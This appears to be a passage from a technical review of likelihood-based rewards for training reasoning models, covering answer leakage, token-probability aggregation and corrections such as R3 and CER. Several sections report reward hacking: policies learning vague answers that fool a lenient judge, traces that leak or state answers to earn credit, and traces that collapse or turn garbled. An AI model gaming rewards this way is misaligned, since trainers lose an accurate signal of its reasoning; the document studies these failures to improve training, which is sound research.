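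Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a different fault, in which a model finds the answer by guessing, searching or checking candidates when the problem calls for a derivation. They found this in 8 to 44 percent of correct answers to hard science questions, depending on the model. One task was to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. The researchers count this as a failure because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But the multiplication proves the answer, so a trainer who wants correct answers might want to reinforce the method.

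These definitions explain much of the spread in the figures. On questions a model can already solve, a correct answer is good evidence that the reasoning was mostly sound, so an outcome reward will usually reinforce good reasoning. A correct answer is weaker evidence on the hardest questions, where training can improve the model most.

### When the protection fails

The argument about guessing assumes that the policy has no access to the answer, the reward equals the exact-match rate, the policy is also the scorer, and each trace receives a single reward. Training methods often violate at least one of these assumptions.

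A model can state the answer without risk if a retrieved document contains it or the trainer has shown it to the model that writes the trace. Every bare statement then earns 0.93, compared with 0.95 for a derivation that takes more work. Memory can have a similar effect. Training many times on the same questions reinforces lucky guesses, so the policy gets better at guessing those answers without getting better at new questions.

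The reward can also diverge from exact match because of how it combines token probabilities. Under the log-probability reward, the guessing policy from the example averages −3.70, while writing no trace earns $\log 0.20 = -1.61$. The policy can therefore raise its reward by 2.1 by writing no trace, although its success rate barely changes. The mean token probability has a similar problem, since it can rise while the decisive word stays wrong. Designers cannot easily avoid such rewards, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that the log-probability was the only variant that worked well for both short and long answers. The protection is therefore strongest for short answers, which a program can often check anyway.

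When the scorer is a different model, the policy may learn to write text that sways the scorer but would not change the policy's own answer. The same statement can have little effect on one scorer but decide the score another gives. When Liu placed a wrong number just before the final answer, small Qwen and Llama models copied it in 87 to 95 percent of cases, while a small Gemma model did so in 12 to 19 percent.

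Rewarding individual steps can also give credit to the wrong step, even though the step gains add up to the gain of the whole trace. Suppose the three steps of a derivation raise $p(102)$ from 0.20 to 0.30, then to 0.60 and finally to 0.95. Their gains are 0.41, 0.69 and 0.46. If the trace instead opens with "the answer is 102", that sentence gains 1.54 without deriving anything, which leaves only 0.02 for the entire derivation. If the training program also ignores negative step gains, a wrong guess is not penalized, and correcting it later earns a large reward.

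### The Bayes identity

The gain can also be written in terms of the trace's own probability. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(z \mid x, a^*) = \frac{p(a^* \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)}{p(a^* \mid x)}.$$

Dividing by $p(z \mid x)$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(a^* \mid x, z) - \log p(a^* \mid x) = \log p(z \mid x, a^*) - \log p(z \mid x).$$

The left side is the likelihood gain. The right side compares how probable the trace is for a writer who knows the answer and for one who does not. A trace thus has a high gain if knowing the answer makes a writer more likely to produce it. This is true of both derivations of the right answer and plain statements of it.

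*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses the same identity to reward an assistant for asking useful questions. The user knows the goal, and the reward is high when the user's reply is much more likely given that goal than in general. A reply that states the goal outright is ideal in this setting, whereas a reasoning trace that states the answer outright is leaking it. The formula does not distinguish between the two.

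*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao et al., 2025) uses the identity to argue that showing a model the reference answer helps it find good reasoning. It proves that conditioning on the answer multiplies the probability of each trace by $p(a^* \mid x, z)$ divided by its average over all traces, so traces with above-average values become more common. The proof is correct, but it defines a good trace as one that makes the answer probable. Suppose the policy's success rate on a hard question is 1 percent. Conditioning then makes a correct derivation with $p(a^* \mid x, z) = 0.95$ about 95 times as common, and a lucky guess that only states the answer, with a value of 0.93, about 93 times as common. If such guesses outnumbered correct derivations ten to one before conditioning, the ratio is about the same afterwards.

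The identity holds only if the probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they all follow from one joint distribution over traces and answers. In particular, $p(a^* \mid x)$ must equal the average of $p(a^* \mid x, z)$ over the traces the policy writes. Researchers usually compute the no-trace probability by making the model answer at once, which gives a different quantity. In the 17 × 6 example it is 0.20, while the average for the policy that does the multiplication is 0.856. Putting 0.20 into the identity would make correct derivations 4.75 times more probable once the answer is known, but the policy already writes them 90 percent of the time, so their total probability would exceed 1.

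With the coherent baseline of 0.856, the sound derivation has a gain of only 0.10. By Jensen's inequality, the average gain over the policy's own traces can never be positive with this baseline. It can be positive with a no-trace baseline because writing a trace lets the model do work that it cannot do when it answers immediately. The choice of baseline therefore matters when researchers interpret the size of a gain or replace one side of the identity with the other.

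The right side has a similar problem. To estimate $p(z \mid x, a^*)$, researchers usually put the reference answer in the prompt. Lin and colleagues also instruct the model to write as if discovering the solution for the first time, without hinting that it has seen the answer. That instruction changes which traces are likely, and a model's probabilities under two different prompts need not satisfy Bayes' rule.

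Current models do not reliably satisfy such rules. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven recent models, in separate calls, for the probability of an event, the probabilities of its possible hidden causes, and the probability of the event given each cause. By the law of total probability, the last two determine the first. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within about two percentage points of the implied value on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had sizable inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Every model was nearly consistent on the synthetic problems that supplied all the numbers. Gemini and Haiku had large errors on claims that combined several uncertain statements described only in words, while DeepSeek's persistent errors also arose when every number was given.

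Potash tested probabilities that the models wrote down, whereas likelihood rewards use token probabilities, which older work also found to be inconsistent. *CONTESTS* (2024) reports significant discrepancies between equivalent ways of computing the joint probability of neighboring pieces of text. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that the probability of a sequence should not depend on the order in which a model predicts its parts, but notes that in experiments with trained models it does. A reward computed from a copy of the model that is shown the answer may therefore rank traces differently from the likelihood gain it is supposed to equal.

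### Why deleting the answer is not enough

Deleting the reference answer from the trace before scoring it does not solve the problem. A derivation is sound only if the answer follows from it, so every sound derivation makes its answer predictable to a competent reader, either by stating it or by leaving it one short step away. Without its last number, the derivation in the example reads "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so", which leaves only an addition to do. Deleting 60 and 42 as well would remove the argument. Deletion also misses leaks such as "six more than 96", which gives the answer without containing the string "102".

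Liu's experiments show how much credit sound reasoning can lose when part of it is deleted. Cutting correct solutions off before the right answer first appeared reduced the small Qwen model's accuracy from 100 to 40 percent and Llama's to 18 percent. Both models still did much better than with no trace, when their accuracy was 11 and 2 percent. In about three quarters of the problems the models could still solve, a single operation on the last visible number gave the answer. So the remaining text helped, but often because it stopped just short of the result.

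Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, used masking to study why the probability of a model's own answer becomes a poor guide to its correctness after the model has reasoned. They tested models that answer questions about images and measured how well this probability ranks right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On questions that require general knowledge, the score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking every mention of the answer in the trace raised the score to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Most of the effect in this test therefore came from explicit mentions, and the researchers attribute the small remainder to what the rest of the trace implies. On mathematical questions, random masking also damaged the ranking considerably, which suggests that masks can remove necessary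 parts of the reasoning.

Some researchers use the size of the gain to detect leaks. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) defines a score for the share of the answer's initial improbability that a trace removes. Valid reasoning should remove some of it, but the paper treats a disproportionately high share as a sign that the trace encodes the answer, even after masking. This test has little power for short answers. In the 17 × 6 example, the sound derivation removes 97 percent and the bare statement 95 percent. The test is more plausible for long answers, because an argument can establish an answer's content without determining its exact wording, so a trace that makes every word predictable has probably copied some of them.

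Jiang and colleagues describe leaking and legitimate content as "deeply entangled" in ordinary language. Whether "102" is a leak depends on how it got into the trace. A policy that has just multiplied 17 by 6 and a model that has copied the answer from its prompt can write the same sentence, and a scorer that reads only that sentence must give both the same score.

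## How do wording and format distort the reward, and what corrects for it?

The probability of a reference answer depends on its phrasing, its length and its place in the response template, as well as on the fact it states. Researchers have proposed corrections for most of these effects, usually by changing how the token probabilities combine into one number.

### One improbable word

If even one token is improbable, for example because the trace makes a synonym more likely, the product of token probabilities becomes tiny. This does no harm under GRPO if the token is equally improbable after every trace, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels a common factor. But small differences between traces can distort the reward. If one trace raises an unlikely word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.0001, its reward grows tenfold, which can outweigh the rest of the answer. If the reward is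 the mean token probability instead, the same change adds only 0.000009 for a ten-token answer.

Yu and colleagues also trained RLPR with the product in place of the mean. Accuracy was 21.9 points lower on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems (33.5 percent instead of 55.4), and 22.3 points lower on Minerva. The untrained model had scored 41.4 and 37.6 percent, so training on the product lowered both scores. The training data for this test had no limit on reference length. In their reproduction of VeriFree, which keeps only references shorter than seven tokens, the product raised both scores above the untrained model's, to 47.6 and 49.0 percent.

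The formula in the paper takes the $n$-th root of the product, while the examples compare plain products, so it is not quite clear which the test used. The root reduces the effect (the two traces from RLPR's example would score 0.18 and 0.32 instead of 0.0063 and 0.0315), but a single token can still dominate.

### A wrong start followed by easy tokens

The mean has the opposite flaw. Teacher forcing corrects a wrong first word before the scorer reaches the second, so the mean can stay high while the decisive word is wrong. Suppose the question is how the solubility of oxygen in water changes, and the reference answer is "decreases as the temperature rises". These invented probabilities compare two traces:

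| Trace | decreases | as | the | temperature | rises | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that solubility increases | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Concludes that it decreases, in other words | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

After the wrong trace, the scorer gives "decreases" a probability of 0.05. After that word, the rest of the sentence is as predictable as it would be after "increases". The wrong trace therefore ranks first by the mean and last by the product.

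The mean does register the error, but the decisive token has a weight of only $1/n$. Yu and colleagues show a response that put two options in the wrong order and lost probability mainly at the one token of the reference where the order mattered. In the five-token example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 on the decisive word lowers the mean by 0.18. In a 100-token answer, the same fall would lower it by 0.009. On short answers, the mean still ranked responses better than the product did in Yu and colleagues' comparison with human judgments, so the flaw probably matters more as answers get longer.

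### Long answers dilute the signal

In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied tasks whose reference answers run to hundreds of tokens. They inspected several dozen questions by hand and found that most reference tokens had nearly the same probability whatever the reasoning trace. Typically, only 2 to 3 percent of the tokens had probabilities that varied with the quality of the reasoning, and in a set of legal contracts the share was often less than 1 percent.

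They then worked out what averaging does to such an answer. Suppose one of $t$ tokens depends on the reasoning, and a good trace raises its probability by $\delta$. The mean rises by $\delta/t$. The other tokens fluctuate from trace to trace with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$. If these fluctuations are independent, they partly cancel, and their mean has a standard deviation of about $\sigma_0/\sqrt{t}$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the good trace's advantage is roughly

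$$\frac{\delta/t}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{t}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{t}}.$$

If the fluctuations have a positive correlation $\rho$, they no longer cancel. This could happen when a trace in a casual style makes every formal phrase of the reference slightly less probable. The standard deviation of the mean then levels off near $\sigma_0\sqrt{\rho}$, and the advantage shrinks in proportion to $1/t$:

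$$\frac{\delta/t}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\rho}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\rho}}\cdot\frac{1}{t}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$ and $\sigma_0=0.05$, the advantage is 1.0 at 100 tokens and 0.5 at 400 if the noise is independent across tokens. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1, the advantage falls to about 0.30 at 100 tokens and 0.08 at 400.

The derivation assumes that a longer answer still has only one informative token. If the share of informative tokens stayed constant and their likelihoods rose and fell together, the signal in the mean would not shrink, and independent noise would cancel better in longer answers. Xu and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that teacher forcing makes informative tokens overlap. Once the first is in the context, the later ones are easier to predict and add less signal.

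In one of their examples, the task was to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one trace, the model correctly worked out that an overview section had moved and adjusted the paragraph, but omitted some section numbers. In another, it gave up. The plain aggregate ranked the second trace higher because the first, though better, made a single token, "2", less probable. A revised paragraph usually keeps much of the original text, so a model that changes nothing can still predict most of the reference.

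### Weighting the tokens that vary

Xu and colleagues' correction, the Reasoning Reflection Reward or R3, gives more weight to reference tokens whose probability differs between the traces of a group. The reward of trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\text{clip}(p_{ij},\,0.05,\,0.85), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\omega\sigma_j}}{\sum_k e^{\omega\sigma_k}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ after trace $i$, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that probability across the group, and $\omega$ controls the emphasis. The limits are approximate. Clipping flattens differences among tokens that are always easy, and among tokens that are always improbable because the reference uses an unusual style. In the revision example, the extra weight went to "gives", "existing" and a full stop, and the better trace came out ahead.

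The table gives results for Qwen3-14B, except on FinQA, where the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model. For paragraph revision (ParaRev) and medical questions (RaR-Medicine), the score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. ContractNLI scores are F1 values, which combine precision and recall, averaged over three labels. FinQA scores measure accuracy on financial calculations.

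| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Mean log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Mean probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Mean probability with clipping | 55.1 | 53.4 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| R3 (clipping and weights) | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Average reference length in tokens | 258 | 116 | 1,204 | 6 |

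On ParaRev, R3 beats the mean probability by 3.5 points, of which the weights contribute 2.7. On the medical questions, clipping contributes more than the weights. Training is also faster with R3, which took 96 steps on ParaRev to reach the level at which the mean probability peaked after 288. The gain on ContractNLI is smaller than on ParaRev, although ContractNLI's references are almost five times as long. Xu and colleagues explain that these references follow a fixed data format whose tokens are nearly always certain, so little noise dilutes the signal.

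The log-probability's weak results conflict with Kwiatkowski and colleagues' recommendation to use it for long answers. Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness to tokens with probabilities below 0.01, where negligible changes in probability can swing the logarithm between −4 and −25. The two groups used different tasks and models, and no experiment yet explains the disagreement.

How strongly R3 emphasizes tokens depends on whether it uses the standard deviation of their probabilities or of their log-probabilities. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.5. With $\omega=2$, the highest value the researchers used, the largest possible weight is then only about 2.7 times the smallest. If 8 tokens in a 258-token answer had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the rest did not vary, the 8 tokens' share of the total weight would rise from 3.1 to 5.5 percent.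 But the researchers' illustration of the method uses log-probabilities, which can vary more. That would fit their report that values of $\omega$ above 4 concentrate the weight on a tiny set of tokens.

Weights cannot help when no token varies much, because GRPO then amplifies the remaining noise. Both groups therefore discard questions on which the traces' scores hardly differ. RLPR's filter compares the standard deviation of the rewards with a threshold that follows that deviation's recent average. Removing the filter lowered the score by 2.9 points on TheoremQA and 1.4 on Minerva. Xu and colleagues' filter uses only the 10% of reference tokens that vary most. Adding it to R3 raised the ParaRev score from 57.8 to 59.8, while adding RLPR's filter raised it to 58.6.

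### Does high variance mark reasoning?

A token's probability varies across traces whenever some traces make the token easier to predict, whatever the reason. Suppose a medical reference answer contains "myocardial infarction", but half of the traces contain "heart attack" instead. The token "myocardial" might have a probability of 0.8 after the traces that match the reference's wording and 0.1 after the others, a standard deviation of 0.35. A token that separates the right dose from a wrong one could have the same probabilities, and R3 would give both tokens the same weight.

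A leak can even increase the weight of the leaked words, because tokens whose probability varies more across traces get more weight. If one trace in sixteen contains the reference's wording and raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, that token's standard deviation becomes 0.15, while that of a token no trace affects stays near zero.

Xu and colleagues' analysis does not rule this out. They manually looked for tokens whose variation matched their own ranking of the responses. This shows that such tokens exist, but not what share of high-variance tokens they make up. They also ran a simulation with groups of 16 traces and references of 25 to 750 tokens, in which R3 followed the informative tokens better than either average did. But they made the informative tokens the ones with high variance, which assumes the point in question.

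Results after training are better evidence. On ParaRev, Xu and colleagues measured how much the models' answers overlapped with the reference wording. Their full method, which adds the question filter and checks on the final answers, raised the overlap score from 56.4 to 61.7 and won 63.7 percent of comparisons. Training directly on overlap raised the score to 77.2 but won only 40.8 percent, and supervised training on the reference answers won 43.1 percent. The gains therefore do not come from simply imitating the reference's wording. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that R3 can still reward a flawed trace that makes the reference tokens more probable.

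A scheme from *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by its probability under a frozen baseline model. These weights do not depend on the current reasoning traces, so a trace that leaks the answer cannot raise the weights of the leaked tokens. But the frozen model may assign a token low probability because the fact is hard or because the wording is unusual, so the weights do not isolate the tokens that depend on reasoning.

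### Templates and the cut before the answer

The prompt template specifies the layout of the policy's response, such as an answer in a box or between tags. All traces in a group share the template, so it does not directly favor any one of them. But it can change how strongly the answer's probability depends on the trace, and a trace that departs from the layout may score badly for that reason alone.

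Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three templates: VeriFree's own, DeepSeek-R1's, and a version that moves the format instructions into the user's message. RLPR performed about equally well with all three, and its responses converged to similar lengths. VeriFree's average over seven benchmarks dropped by 8.0 points at step 400 under one template, its own. But in the main comparison, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriFree worked better with its own template than with RLPR's. The test therefore shows that VeriFree can be sensitive to the template, but not that any particular template is bad. RLPR also needed some adjustment for Llama and Gemma, where Yu and colleagues removed the tags around the reasoning and lowered the sampling temperature to keep the output from degenerating.

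Splitting the trace from the answer can also distort the reward if the split leaves a token sequence that the policy would never write. Zhou and colleagues cut after "<answer" because standard vocabularies contain no token that joins the final "r" to ">". They decided against a special marker token because a pretrained model would never have seen it.

For long answers, where the cut falls seems to matter less. When Xu and colleagues left the policy's own answer in the context and scored the reference after it, R3 won 57.5 percent of comparisons on ParaRev, against 57.8 percent with the usual cut, and 54.3 percent on the medical questions, against 54.2 percent. This is convenient for models that do not mark where their reasoning ends. But R3 then measures the effect of all the preceding text, which may include an answer worded like the reference, rather than the effect of the reasoning alone.

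### Subtracting the score without a trace

Some reference answers, such as "No" to a yes-or-no question, are easy to guess from the question alone. RLPR corrects for this by subtracting the score the reference answer gets without a reasoning trace. When Yu and colleagues left the correction out, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva.

*NOVER* leaves this step out as redundant, since group normalization cancels any baseline that all the traces share. RLPR's loss is compatible with this because RLPR also clips negative results to zero. Take four traces with scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70, and a score of 0.50 without a trace:

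| Score | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage without the correction | −1.18 | −0.51 | +0.17 | +1.52 |
| After subtracting 0.50 | −1.18 | −0.51 | +0.17 | +1.52 |
| After subtracting 0.50 and clipping at zero | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

Clipping removes the differences among traces that do no better than an immediate answer, and it turns the third trace's small positive advantage into a negative one. It also causes RLPR's filter to drop questions so easy that no trace improves on the immediate answer, because every reward becomes zero. The measured loss could come from either effect, or partly from chance, since 2.7 points on TheoremQA's 747 questions is about 20 questions. Training a version that subtracts without clipping would separate these explanations, but Yu and colleagues did not do this.

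The group's average matters more in methods that rely on it alone, such as VeriFree. When Zhou and colleagues removed VeriFree's leave-one-out baseline, final accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, fell by more than three points.

Subtracting the same baseline from every trace in a group cannot remove the effect of a cue inside a trace. If a derivation and a stock phrase each raise the reference answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.7, both still have a gain of 0.2 after the 0.5 baseline is subtracted.

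An example that *NOVER* presents as a success shows how hard it is to tell better reasoning from matching wording. The question was how the body eliminates excess cholesterol, and the reference answer names the "gastrohepatic cycle", a term that also appears in the question. The preferred trace had a perplexity of 1.406 and used that term in its first sentence. The other trace, at 1.516, opened with the excretion of bile acids instead. *NOVER* describes the first as clearly better science, but that trace wrongly places the conversion of cholesterol into bile acids in the small intestine. The second correctly places it in the liver, though it makes a different mistake about dietary fiber. The preference may owe as much to the repeated term as to the physiology, and subtracting a shared baseline would leave the difference between the two scores unchanged.

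### Other correct wordings

The corrections so far still score a single wording of the reference answer, so the choice of reference affects what the model learns. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human-written references with ones from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trained model's win rate on ParaRev fell from 63.7 to 57.4 percent, slightly below the 58.9 percent that the Claude references themselves achieved. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers for VeriFree by sampling from a trained model and keeping the answers that a rule-based checker accepted. This works only where such a checker exists.

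*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (CER) scores the answer that the policy actually gave. Its reward for an answer $a$ is the average probability of the reference over the traces that could have led to $a$:

$$\rho(a, a^*) = \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, a)}\big[\pi(a^* \mid x, z')\big].$$

A model cannot easily sample traces conditioned on a given answer, so the method applies Bayes' rule to $M$ ordinary traces, which it can take from the rollout group:

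$$\rho(a, a^*) \approx \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi(a \mid x, z_j)\,\pi(a^* \mid x, z_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \pi(a \mid x, z_j)}.$$

This is an average of the reference answer's probability, weighting each trace by how probable it makes the answer $a$. Suppose the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic and the reference answer is "No". In an invented group of three traces, the first two conclude that it is not and the third that it is, so "No" has probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.02. The answer "It is not deterministic" has probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.01 after the same traces, so its reward is $0.270/0.51 = 0.53$. The answer "Yes", with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.80, gets $0.053/0.87 = 0.06$. An exact-match check would give both answers zero. In the paper's example on this question, sixteen responses contained ten different wordings of "no", and all received a positive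 reward.

Identical answers receive identical rewards, whatever their traces. This reduces but does not eliminate the effect of cues in a single trace. If only one trace makes an unusual answer probable, that trace dominates the weighted average, and the reward is close to the probability of the reference answer given that trace alone.

CER can also reward wrong answers. In one training example, the model had to count the multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in 3. The correct answer, 14, received a reward of 0.752, while 13 received 0.313 and 94 almost nothing. The paper attributes the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula does not measure numerical distance. The reward rises when the same traces make both answers probable, which happens when the answers mean the same thing but also when the model is uncertain which is correct. If every trace gave 13 and 14 a probability of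 0.5 each, both would receive a reward of 0.5.

The paper proves that the reward, averaged over the policy's answers, equals the exact-match rate. Training with it still differs from training with an exact-match reward, because the algorithm treats each reward as a fixed number and so can reinforce an answer that almost matches the reference. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for two Qwen3 models, trained either on 50,000 non-mathematical questions or on 7,500 math problems.

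| Reward | 4B, general | 8B, general | 4B, mathematics | 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Trained verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| CER and rule-based checker | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

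CER beats VeriFree by 2.1 to 3.9 points and the trained verifier by at most 1.9, but a rule-based checker does slightly better than CER on mathematics. All six benchmarks use mathematics or multiple-choice questions, so they do not test the free-form answers for which the method should help most. Using more traces improves the estimate but makes the run longer. For the smaller model on general questions, going from one trace to sixteen raised accuracy from 46.4 to 48.7 percent and lengthened the run from 47 to 67 hours.

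Combining CER with the checker gave the best average in every column. Yu and colleagues tried a similar combination on mathematics. They argued that when the reference answer is 200, answering 199 is better than answering 1. Adding their probability reward to a rule-based one raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8 to 48.8 percent but lowered it on Minerva from 50.0 to 49.0 percent.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, add a bonus for answers that differ from the reference. Let $r(a^*)$ be the mean token probability of the reference after the trace, and $r(a)$ that of the policy's own answer. The reward is

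$$0.99\,r(a^*) + 0.01\,\Delta \quad\text{if } \Delta \le r(a^*)/10, \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99\,r(a^*) \quad\text{otherwise},$$

with $\Delta = \max(r(a^*) - r(a),\, 0)$. The policy thus gets the bonus when its own answer is slightly less probable than the reference. The researchers reason that if the model finds both answers about equally probable after the same trace, they probably agree. But a trace that leaves the model undecided between a right and a wrong answer meets the same condition.

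The bonus is also very small. With $r(a^*)=0.80$, the gap can be at most 0.08, so the bonus cannot exceed 0.0008. In a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05, that changes an advantage by at most about 0.016. The bonus could matter mainly in groups whose rewards are otherwise almost identical.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that DARL outperforms RLPR with Qwen2.5-7B, by 1.3 points on average across six reasoning benchmarks and by 9.5 across seven benchmarks of logic, programming and writing. Most of the 1.3-point gain comes from one mathematics competition, AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 16.3 to 23.3 percent. To test the effect on wording, they had another model rephrase the reference answers and checked 2,000 of the rephrasings by hand. DARL gave both the rephrasings and the originals a higher probability than RLPR did, as expected if it accepts more wordings.

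The 9.5 points look much less impressive when DARL is compared with its own run without the bonus. On three of the seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 52.8 percent, the run without the bonus 59.2, and DARL 62.6. The run without the bonus should be nearly the same method as RLPR, yet it scored 6.4 points higher, almost two thirds of the gap between RLPR and DARL. Only the remaining 3.45 points can come from the bonus. The largest contribution to that average gain is a 5.5-point rise on the programming benchmark HumanEval+, or nine of its 164 problems.

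## What happens when a model is trained hard on the reward?

A likelihood reward that ranks an untrained model's responses well can stop doing so once the model adapts to it. Reasoning traces have grown into garbled text or shrunk to a few tokens, and on one editing task the model stopped making edits.

### Traces that explode or vanish

*NOVER* reports two opposite failures when the policy was trained only on ranked perplexity and a reward for correct tags. In some runs, the responses became overlong and garbled and lost their tags. In others, the reasoning trace shrank to as little as a keyword naming the question's academic discipline. *NOVER* calls the underlying problem the "curse of proxy" and attributes both failures to a scorer that isn't updated. The scorer keeps scoring traces by what would have helped the initial model, while the policy moves further from that model.

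Surface cues and padding may also have played a part, though *NOVER* tests neither explanation. A keyword such as "biology" makes the field's vocabulary more probable without determining the answer. The length adjustment in the perplexity formula, $N = 1+\log|z|$, could reward padding because it rises from 5.6 for a trace of 100 tokens to 8.6 for one of 2,000. If the reference tokens have an average log-probability of −2 after both traces, the perplexity is 1.43 for the short trace and 1.26 for the long one. Padding therefore improves the trace's rank here unless it pushes the average log-probability below about −3.1.

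Its repairs are to synchronize the scorer with the policy, to add an *efficiency reward*, and to pay the other rewards only for correctly tagged responses. The efficiency reward is the share of the other valid responses in the group that a response beats on both counts, with a shorter trace and a lower perplexity. The total is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + \mathbf{1}\{R_{\text{format}}=1\}\,(R_{\text{rank}} + R_{\text{efficiency}}).$$

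Suppose a group has three valid responses, with traces of 100, 200 and 400 tokens and perplexities of 1.30, 1.35 and 1.25, and a fourth that is garbled and has no tags. If only the best perplexity rank earns a point, the 400-token trace gets 2 points, one for its tags and one for its rank. The 100-token trace gets 1.5, one for its tags and 0.5 for being both shorter and lower in perplexity than one of the other two valid responses. The 200-token trace gets 1 and the garbled response gets 0. The efficiency reward does not encourage one-word traces, because a shorter trace earns it only if its perplexity is also lower, but a long trace can still get the highest total through its perplexity rank.

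The ablation tracked response length during training, so it is evidence about length more than about reasoning. Synchronization removed most of the instability, though lengths still exploded occasionally. With the efficiency reward and the format condition, but apparently without synchronization, the policy recovered from failures because broken responses earned no reward, but it kept failing again. Only the full combination kept lengths stable. During training, the share of traces that simply recalled a fact rose notably, which *NOVER* interprets as the model learning to skip redundant steps.

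*NOVER* also states that training remained stable for over 200,000 steps. Its listed settings cap training at 5,000 steps, and runs usually ended early, once the validation reward stopped improving. At the reported speed of two hours per 1,000 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model, 200,000 steps would take almost 17 days. The claim is hard to assess because the paper does not give the model, task or accuracy for this run. Part of the stability may come from the *KL penalty*, a standard term that discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting model. *NOVER* gives it a coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times the value that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used on mathematics.

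Replacing the likelihood reward with a judge model did not prevent reward hacking. On WebInstruct questions, training with a lenient judge lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20.7 to 3.8 percent, because the policy learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted. Accuracy was 21.6 percent with a stricter judge prompt and 36.6 percent with *NOVER*'s own reward.

### Long answers and the loss of the trace

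An outdated scorer cannot be the only cause of vanishing traces. Kwiatkowski and colleagues scored traces with the current policy, and the traces still vanished when the reference answers were long. They trained the same two 3-billion-parameter models as before on NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, and Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. No program can check such answers, so they measured the perplexity of held-out reference answers. The table gives the average trace length in tokens, then the perplexity. Lengths include formatting, so an empty trace counts as 5 tokens.

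| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 474 / 3.62 | 226 / 3.27 | 134 / 3.85 | 84 / 4.04 |
| Probability | 470 / 3.62 | 225 / 3.27 | 59 / 4.84 | 17 / 3.66 |
| Mean token probability | 9 / 3.05 | 10 / 2.78 | 9 / 2.59 | 15 / 2.46 |
| Log-probability | 9 / 3.04 | 5 / 2.77 | 14 / 2.56 | 17 / 2.44 |
| JEPO | 34 / 3.04 | 14 / 2.78 | 15 / 2.57 | 17 / 2.45 |
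| Supervised, no trace | 5 / 3.04 | 5 / 2.77 | 5 / 2.56 | 5 / 2.44 |

On proofs, the plain probability of the reference answer was too small a reward for the models to learn anything from it, so their traces stayed long. The other rewards lowered the perplexity, but only to about the level of supervised training on the answers alone, and the models almost stopped writing traces, which is called *reasoning collapse*.

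A second measurement suggests that the remaining tokens had no effect on the answer's probability. When the researchers averaged the reference answer's probability over 32 traces before taking the logarithm, Llama's score on proofs after log-probability training stayed at −1.1124. By Jensen's inequality, the scores with and without this averaging can be equal only if every trace gives the answer the same probability. On the short-answer problems of MATH, the same averaging raised the score from −0.79 to −0.68, so the answer's probability still depended on the trace. Traces on short-answer problems also shrank early in log-probability training, but they recovered.

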